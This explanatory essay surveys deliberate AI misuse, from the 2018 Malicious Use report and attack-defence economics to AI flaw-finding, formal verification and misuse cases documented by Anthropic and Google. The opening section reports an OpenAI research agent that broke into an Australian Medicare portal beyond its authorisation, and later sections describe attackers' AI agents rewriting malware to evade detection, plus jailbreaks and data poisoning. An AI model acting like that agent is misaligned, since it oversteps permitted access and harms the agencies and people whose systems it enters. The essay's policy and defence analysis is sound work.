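# Deliberate misuse of AI, cooperation between policymakers and researchers, and the risks of concentrated control

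## What counts as misuse of AI?

Misuse of AI is the intentional use of an AI system to achieve harmful outcomes. A fraudster misuses AI by having a language model write thousands of tailored scam messages, and a government misuses it by running face recognition over street cameras to track down its critics. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) said that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed how AI and malicious intent intersect, and much of what it described was still hypothetical. Five years later, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) could already cite automated fraud, fake pornographic images of real people and the persecution of minorities with visual recognition systems.

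### Misuse, accidents and harms that nobody intends

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a different Australian health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics service. It also read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the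 first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Suppose that a criminal had directed a model to break into the same portal and steal what it could find. That would have been misuse, though the technical steps and the damage might have been the same as in the June breach. The June breach was an accident because nobody at OpenAI wanted the portal breached. The definition depends on the aims of the people who run the system, whether or not a model can have aims of its own.

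An accident can still be somebody's fault. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and told the responsible agency on 10 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports the Australian prime minister's complaint that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to help work out how developers and governments should respond to AI behaviour of this kind, "whether malicious or unintentional". Treating malicious and unintentional behaviour together at the response stage is practical, because a defender who finds traces of an intrusion may not know for weeks whether it was malicious.

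Work that makes AI systems more obedient reduces accidents, but it can leave misuse unchanged or make it easier. A model that reliably did what its operators wanted would have left the Medicare portal alone, but the same reliability would make it a better tool for the thief.

Deliberate acts can cause harm that nobody wants. Two companies might each cut a month of safety testing for fear that the other will release first, and safety standards would fall even though neither wants a dangerous product. Brundage and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and exclude it from their study, together with mass unemployment and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast for people to intervene. They considered these threats urgent but left them out because they were studying attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group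 of experts, similarly puts "systemic risks" such as effects on the labour market in a category of their own, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the research literature, sorts each risk by who or what causes it and whether the cause is intentional. Entries on malicious actors and misuse consistently have a human cause and an intentional one. Entries on discrimination or false information mostly have an AI system as the cause, acting unintentionally. The literature is much less consistent about cause and intent in several other areas.

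Definitions of misuse differ on whether it has to be deliberate. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) counts both malicious and accidental behaviour as misuse. It cites the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside a system's intended purpose that might result from predictable human behaviour. Product safety follows the same logic, since a manufacturer has to plan for careless customers as well as hostile ones. Brundage and colleagues keep the phrase "malicious use" for deliberate harm, but they once mention "unintentional forms of AI misuse", with biased algorithms as their example. A count of "AI misuse incidents" can therefore include accidents or leave them out, depending on who did the counting.

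### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began as a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which allow people to repeat what they hear but not to say who said it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave background talks, and the participants discussed possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable.

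Brundage, Avin and their co-authors then drafted the text and sent it to the workshop's participants and other experts. Twenty-six people signed the final text. They came from the two institutes, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) and, according to the official summary of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, nine other institutions. Two of the signatories, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. The signatories admitted that they still disagreed on many points, but they agreed on four recommendations. The first is that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.

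*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years. The University of Cambridge's publicity for the report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gives a longer period, referring to malicious use "in the coming decade". The five years ended in early 2023, so readers can now compare the forecasts with events.

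Within those limits, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computers and the people who use them, such as automated hacking or fraudulent messages that imitate a friend's writing style. Physical security covers harm done with drones, robots and self-driving vehicles. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Biological weapons, now one of the most discussed dangers of AI, are not a separate domain. The paper instead discusses biology as a field whose long experience with dangerous research might hold lessons for AI.

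Misuse also includes both using AI to attack a victim and attacking an AI system that the victim relies on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the first "malicious use" and the second "malicious abuse". Brundage and colleagues describe two methods of abuse. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to a system's training data. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the system misreads it. For instance, a self-driving car might fail to recognise a picture of a stop sign after a few pixels are changed, though a person would still recognise it at once. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds cases that companies and researchers have documented in systems already in use, including the extraction of sensitive training data and the remote control of compromised agents.

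In practice, attacking an AI system often leads to misusing it. A person who tricks a chatbot into dropping its restrictions has attacked the system. If that person then uses the chatbot to help commit fraud, they have also misused it in the ordinary sense.

### Who decides what is harmful?

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use "loosely" as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They add elsewhere that they mean outcomes harmful "from the victim's point of view". This approach is attractive because nobody has to weigh the attacker's reasons, so hacking for a cause still counts as malicious use.

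Read literally, though, the definition covers many practices that most people approve of. Police officers who use AI to break up a terrorist cell intend to compromise that group's security, and its members would call the outcome harmful. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that much of it could be read under various views of what counts as malicious, since the measures it proposes are fairly general.

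Anderljung and Hazell keep the core of this definition, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and exclude accidents and incompetent use. They do not mention the victim's point of view, but they concede that what counts as harmful depends on one's values, which makes misuse "an undeniably contentious and political concept". They therefore focus on fairly clear cases that large parts of society would regard as harmful.

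It is hard to say when surveillance counts as misuse. Brundage and colleagues observe that the same tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. The cameras and the face recognition model may be identical in both cases, and a government that persecutes a minority will usually describe its targets as terrorists or criminals. Anderljung and Hazell cite the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition and predictive policing to persecute Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A United Nations report found that this treatment might amount to crimes against humanity. They also describe the export controls that the United States placed on AI chips bound for China in October 2022, which they carefully say were meant to thwart what Washington "considers Chinese misuses" of AI. A government that judges another country's use of AI to be misuse can cite that judgment to justify denying the country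 hardware.

The clear-case rule works well for theft and fraud, which almost everybody condemns. It works less well for a government's treatment of a minority, because the majority may be content with it, and then it is not a clear case in that society. Brundage and colleagues offer a more useful test when they write that legitimate and illegitimate uses may differ only in degree, or in whether there are appropriate safeguards against abuse. For a surveillance system, that means asking whom it watches and who can stop it, which people can look up even if they disagree about the government.

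### Dual use, safeguards and uplift

Surveillance tools are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both beneficial and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI in general is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". Software that searches programs for weaknesses helps owners fix them and intruders exploit them. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a question to a chatbot about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from a security professional testing an employer's defences, and that the developer often lacks the context to tell which.

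How much a developer can do about misuse depends first on who holds the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps it on company servers, and customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

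Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. Many also use a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks prohibited content. Each measure sometimes fails, so developers combine several. Safeguards also block some harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell found in 2023 that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. One way to reduce the effect of over-blocking is a trusted access programme, which gives verified users, such as security researchers, capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can often remove them. Anderljung and Hazell note that this took trivial effort with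 early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Developers test their safeguards through red teaming, a practice from the military and computer security in which people attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Outside groups also test models. These groups include AI security institutes, which are government bodies with technical staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

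Such tests are often meant to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do, or how much more harm results, with AI than without it. Anderljung and Hazell recount how in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Officials took the comments seriously until the student explained how they were written. The uplift here is the difference between 1,001 and the number of comments the student could have written by hand in the same time. Any figure for uplift depends on what the person without AI may use, since someone with a search engine and a free month is a much stronger baseline than someone with neither.

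### Misuse by users and misuse by those in control

AI can be misused by its users or by those who control it, though most discussion of safeguards focuses on customers and strangers. Users can access a model but do not control its development. They include a swindler with a paid account and a terrorist group with a downloaded open-weight model. Those in control are the company leaders, officials or governments that develop or command an AI system. A government can belong to either group, depending on its relation to the system. It is a user if it rents a commercial chatbot to write propaganda, but it is in control if it orders the construction of its own surveillance system.

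Brundage and colleagues consider how powerful actors could use AI. They point out that authoritarian states can already gather data on most of their citizens but often find it too costly to use, and that AI lowers this cost. In democracies, they write, corporations hold most of the technical means of shaping what people read. Their example is Facebook, which altered the news feeds of more than half a million users in an experiment that became public in 2014, and slightly shifted the emotional tone of those users' own posts. Whether that was misuse depends again on what counts as harm. But Brundage and colleagues leave the centralisation of data and the larger question of corporate and state control over AI outside their scope.

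The distinction matters because most safeguards, such as classifiers and account checks, restrict users, while the people who control the model decide whether to switch those safeguards on. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and, as Information Age reports, lacked the safeguards typical of public models. Nobody at OpenAI had a harmful purpose that day, but an insider who did would not have needed to get past those safeguards. The same holds on a larger scale under concentration of power, in which a small group controls AI capabilities that others cannot match or check. Confining a dangerous capability to one company's servers may well keep it from swindlers, but the company's leaders still have it, and so does any government able to give them orders.

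## How does AI change what attackers and defenders can do?

When Brundage and colleagues tried to forecast AI misuse in 2018, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of survey respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected one within a year. So they used the properties of AI systems to predict how attacks would change if nobody developed adequate defences.

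### Six properties and three changes

AI systems are often efficient, meaning that a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. They are also scalable, meaning that adding computing power or copies gets more of the task done. A police force can run face recognition on many camera feeds for much less than it would pay analysts to watch them. AI systems can also exceed human skill. Programs already beat the best human players at chess and Go in 2018, and Brundage and colleagues saw no reason in principle why human performance should be the limit in other tasks, including harmful ones.

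AI can also give an attacker anonymity and psychological distance. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun does not have to be at the scene or look at the victim. New techniques spread quickly, too. In 2018 researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, though powerful hardware was harder to get. Today outsiders who want their own copy of a model as capable as the frontier ones usually have to wait for an open-weight model to reach that level. Finally, AI systems have their own weaknesses. For example, an attacker can poison their training data.

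The first change Brundage and colleagues infer is that AI expands existing threats. More people can carry out a given attack, each can do so more often, and more targets become worth attacking. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message for one specific victim, often posing as a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, because the fraudster has to pick a victim, research the victim's contacts and write something plausible. If AI does much of that work, the fraudster may not even need to speak the victim's language.

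AI may also make people more willing to attack. Military drone operators, who watch their targets and fire the weapon themselves, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. An attacker who leaves the watching and firing to a machine might feel much less distress.

Recent data fit the prediction that threats will expand. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its model Claude for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of a year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. An account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

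Second, AI creates new threats. Software can convincingly imitate somebody else's voice, which most people cannot do. AI could also choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm too large for any team of people to control. Malicious software on a computer with no network connection cannot receive orders, so it is more useful to an attacker if it can make its own decisions. Defenders also create new targets when they adopt AI. If one central system steers a fleet of robots, a single attack on it can make them all fail at once.

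The third change is to the typical attack. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Anonymity makes attacks harder to trace, and AI systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Effectiveness and targeting depend on the economics of attacking.

### What an attack costs

Attackers have usually had to choose between quantity and quality. A generic scam email fools very few people, but it costs almost nothing to send, so a fraudster can profit by sending millions. A tailored message works far more often but takes hours to prepare. AI weakens this trade-off by making tailoring much less work. In an early demonstration that Brundage and colleagues describe, researchers at the security company ZeroFox built a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests,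 and a high proportion of the targets clicked on the link in the tweet.

Lowering the cost of an attack makes more people worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs c to attempt, succeeds with probability p, and gains the attacker V if it succeeds. It is profitable on average when p × V > c, or V > c / p. For example, a fraudster who spends $50 of labour on each message and succeeds one time in ten (p = 0.1) makes money only on victims who will yield more than $500. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50 without making the messages any more convincing, the threshold falls to $5, and almost anyone with a bank account becomes worth targeting.

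A spam filter that stops nine messages in ten lowers p to 0.01 and raises the threshold from $5 to $50. To restore the old threshold of $500, it would have to stop 99 in 100.

The cost c includes the risk of punishment as well as labour. Suppose each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 penalty, which adds $10 to c. This raises the threshold from $500 to $600 when labour costs $50, and from $5 to $105 when labour costs $0.50. So once labour is nearly free, people with little to steal are protected mostly by attackers' fear of punishment, and an attacker's anonymity does more damage than it used to.

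The formula suits crime for profit better than espionage or terrorism, where V is hard to express in dollars. It also assumes AI can reduce every cost, but a thief may still need accomplices to move the money.

### The balance between attack and defence

Efficiency and scale help defenders too. A large email provider can train one spam filter on the mail of all its users and protect each of them better than they could protect themselves. But Brundage and colleagues point out that centralised defence has drawbacks. A break-in at the centre does more damage, and attackers can buy commercial antivirus software and study what it misses.

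Brundage and colleagues considered the medium term, five or more years ahead, when attackers and defenders would both use AI widely but still need people. They did not predict which side would gain more. They expected developers and governments to restrict access to powerful systems, but doubted that this would stop well-funded attackers, who can steal code, though it could hinder less capable ones. The outcome would also depend on how much each defence cost and how many attacks it worked against. For instance, one general method of detecting forgeries would be more useful than separate tools for photographs, video and audio.

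They thought defenders were likely to prevail where a solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the interests of those who would have to adopt it. They judged the most catastrophic attacks to be the least likely because governments and major corporations, which have the most to lose, would protect themselves first. They expected any balance between attackers and defenders to be short-lived because both sides would keep changing their methods.

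The essayist Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attackers and defenders rarely changes, even with new technology, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a forum post, agrees that the missing trend suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The objection seems right, because if attackers could win easily, their targets might give in without a fight, and few people would die.

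A better way to study the balance is to model a particular kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. They found that equal increases often shift the balance. For example, a country that walls off half its border gains little, because an invader can go around the wall. Walling off the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection.

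Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to software flaws. Suppose that a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which are a fraction (N − D) / N of the total. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With ten flaws in the system, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows.

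This pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop an attack there.
- A defender who invests enough can cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real harm if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall around a ship. If each interceptor hits half the time and both sides fire equal numbers, five missiles get through when each side fires ten, and fifty get through when each side fires a hundred.

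In the model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automation to help attackers at first and defenders eventually, if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones. They also noted that the early period might be less dangerous if attackers and defenders use similar tools, because they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

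### AI as a finder of flaws in 2026

In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that could attack other systems while defending themselves. The winning program later did poorly against human experts. Three years later, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that people still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI systems now find flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Hendrix and Faler date the change to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not at first release to the general public. By 13 November, the number of flaws disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update.

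Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations, has seen AI-assisted vulnerability reports improve. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described receiving many worthless reports earlier, including a polite and confident one about a function that did not exist. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. Many reports still came in, but most were now good, and several people often reported the same flaw because they had run the same tools.

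The duplicates are modest evidence that similar tools find the same flaws. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and if good reports about it are still arriving, defenders of less-studied software are probably far from finding every flaw. The total of 100,000 doesn't show how close they are, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. It also counts disclosed flaws, most of which may never be used in an attack.

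### Proofs that a program cannot crash

A defender can also try to show that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Formal verification does this by proving mathematically that the program meets a precise specification for every input within stated limits. Ordinary testing cannot show this, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification has usually taken experts years, which is too long for most projects.

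In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, announced that Claude had written proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone can inspect and build into other programs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it.

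The project turned these existing tests into specifications. A test might show that a program had survived every input so far, but the specification required it to survive any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then had to prove that the compiled program met the specification. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

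Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a small program called a proof checker verifies every step and rejects any proof with a gap in it. This is why the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted that AI would make formal verification common. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In most other work, a person has to catch an AI system's mistakes.

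Formal proofs about software could help defenders more than better searching for flaws does, because a proof rules out a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find each one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs as a response to AI that can easily find and exploit bugs. It considers the standard defences no longer sufficient against such AI.

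The proofs are limited to 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system running on a RISC-V processor. Far more computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. The security firm Zellic has since used frontier models, guided by human experts, to produce a proof for a complete x86 program. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this proof is the first of its kind.

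A proof also covers only what its specification states. A proof that a login page never crashes does not show that the page rejects a wrong password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their firm sells verification services, so it has an interest in this view, but the logic is sound. The Claude project avoided much of the difficulty by reusing existing tests. Specifying what a bank's payment system should and should not allow would take far more human judgement.

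### Why fixes arrive late

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The first delay is checking whether a report is correct, which Stenberg says takes maintainers hours or days per report, while the fix itself is usually quick. AI tools are good at finding bugs but still weak at judging which ones matter for security, and their reports rarely include a fix. GitHub and Microsoft have tried checking AI findings before sending them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

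Programmers usually fix a flaw in the newest working copy of the code first, and sometimes nobody copies the fix into the versions that people actually use. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions "backport gaps". Bressers (2026) observes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that looking for them used to be very hard and is now very easy. Presumably it is easier for attackers too.

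Once a patch is released, every organisation that uses the software has to install it, and a hasty update can break something else. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite them as a sign that rushed patches were causing failures. A hospital or an airline has good reason to test an update before installing it, but it remains exposed during the testing.

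Attackers can learn about a software flaw from the work done to fix it. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret until a corrected version is ready, but they do much of their work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now use public clues to work out how to attack a flaw. This leaves users less time to install the fix before an attack.

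Garfinkel and Dafoe leave these delays out of their formula by assuming that a flaw is useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. The table uses illustrative numbers to extend their ten-flaw example to a computer whose owner has installed only half of the available fixes.

| Flaws found by each side, out of 10 | Usable flaws, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, half the fixes installed |
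|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When half the fixes are missing, the attacker gains from every increase in effort, even if the defender's search is perfect. On these assumptions, AI that finds flaws would eventually make a well-maintained computer safer, but would make a neglected one steadily more dangerous to own.

Brundage and colleagues foresaw this division. One of their fictional scenarios begins with large companies using AI to find and fix their own security flaws. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same methods. Fully updated computers mostly resist, but the criminals infect hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices and demand 300 euros from each victim. Brundage and colleagues also expected the poorly protected in the real world to include individuals, small businesses, underfunded governments and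 companies slow to adopt new technology. Bank of America could bring in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, but a dentist's office cannot.

People harmed by weak security often cannot improve it themselves. For example, a shop's customers cannot patch the server that leaks their data. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest regulation, or protection that is cheap or built into widely used products. Relying on large technology firms for this protection would give them more power, but charities can supply some of it, as the Mozilla Foundation does with its free web browser.

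Money would also help the projects that write the fixes. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that AI coding tools are giving open-source maintainers more code to review, while many projects have no reliable funding. In October 2026, many websites went down in the same week that security specialists were discussing a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of sites. Quintin (2026) used the occasion to argue for more support in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*.

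### Deception and disease

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, and neither seems to fit their conditions well. A company can fix a program once and copy the fix to every machine, but it cannot do the same with its employees. If each of 100 employees independently has a 99% chance of spotting a fraudulent message, there is still a 63% chance that at least one falls for it. Brundage and colleagues expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hacking, and noted that even security experts fall for well-targeted messages. The usual advice to look out for clumsy writing also helps less when a model writes the message.

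Defenders can do better if they stop depending on each person's judgement. A company might require two people to approve a large payment, or have staff call back on a number they already know. Such rules work even if an attacker imitates the boss's voice perfectly. They work less well against propaganda, which targets people's beliefs and involves no payment to hold up. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, suggests that people may eventually need AI to filter information continuously before it reaches them.

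Biological defence is slower still. A software company can write a patch in a day and send it to a billion devices, while a new vaccine must go through development, trials and manufacture before people can receive it one at a time. Defenders also cannot redesign the human body to remove its weaknesses, as they might with a program. General measures such as cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks therefore look valuable, because they can help against many pathogens, including unfamiliar ones. Biological attackers also face more obstacles than hackers do. A hacker can retry an attack thousands of times in a night with almost no effort, but somebody who wants to spread a disease needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and advice from a model removes only part of that difficulty.

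## How have people misused AI so far?

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies that sell AI. These companies can read their customers' requests, so they sometimes see a crime being prepared before any victim notices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the fullest account so far, covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They include computer intrusion, fraud, propaganda, surveillance, weapons work, worrying biological research and attempts to copy Anthropic's models. Except in one copying case, the people behind these operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Fable and Mythos.

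Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of what people can do with AI, but they don't reliably show how often people do it.

### Computer intrusion

One case involves a suspected Russian espionage group. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that the group only scanned or planned to attack. Anthropic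 found that the group stole mail from at least eight organisations, the software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

Malicious software is normally useful only for a short time, because security companies learn to recognise it and the spies have to write something new. This group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its software, and to rewrite it until they no longer did. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In the formula from the previous section, the agents stop c, the cost of an attempt, from rising each time a defender detects the software. Anthropic says that "at least in theory" capable attackers can now rewrite their software faster than defenders can write new detections.

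Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours. A lone French-speaking activist used AI to target 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search security products and network equipment for weaknesses around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

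Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a government is behind it. Its cases support this, but not all of the attackers were beginners. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched machines and phishing, and AI let a few people try these methods on dozens of victims at once.

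The share of a cyberattack that AI can run by itself has changed quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at four to six decision points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. In May 2026, Google found an attacker with a working exploit for a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) and believed that AI had helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery of the flaw may have prevented this, according to the company's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

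In September 2026, Google described criminals who had built and launched a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. Google had not yet seen AI carry out the whole process, from finding a zero-day to using it on a real victim, without human help. State-backed groups mostly used AI for simpler tasks. An Iranian group, for example, used AI to find email addresses and translate the stories the group told its victims, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

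Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described this activity as having crossed "a significant threshold". Google believed it had found the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' system watches for security updates to popular software, works out which flaw each update fixes, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

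This is an advance on September, but a smaller one than "first" implies, because a system that starts from a published fix is exploiting a flaw somebody else has already found. Google also had to reconstruct the operation from files on the attackers' server, and it identified them only as Russian speakers, from comments in their code. Automated attacks can also fail in large numbers. After the makers of PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

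Otto also gives Google's count of zero-days that attackers exploited, which averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. The rise came as AI became much better at finding flaws, but the count does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not. The count would also rise if investigators looked harder.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to classify what the user had done. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 methods. Two thirds of the users had sought help writing malicious software.

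Each account then got a risk score from 0 to 100 with three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Security analysts usually multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them instead. They give the example of a beginner experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces an attack that can spread by itself. If, for illustration, each part were worth up to 10 points, this user might get 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 7 for potential damage. Multiplying these would give 0 and the case would go unnoticed, while adding them would give 16 out of 30, which is enough for someone to review it.

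However, the total does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Someone whose malicious software never left a laptop can still get a fairly high score.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what users asked for. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while requests to list the accounts on a system, which usually come from someone already inside it, rose by 8.9%. Improved models may also have contributed, because the score includes the model's contribution, and the same user with a better model could move up a category. Next year's figures will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to catch the riskiest users.

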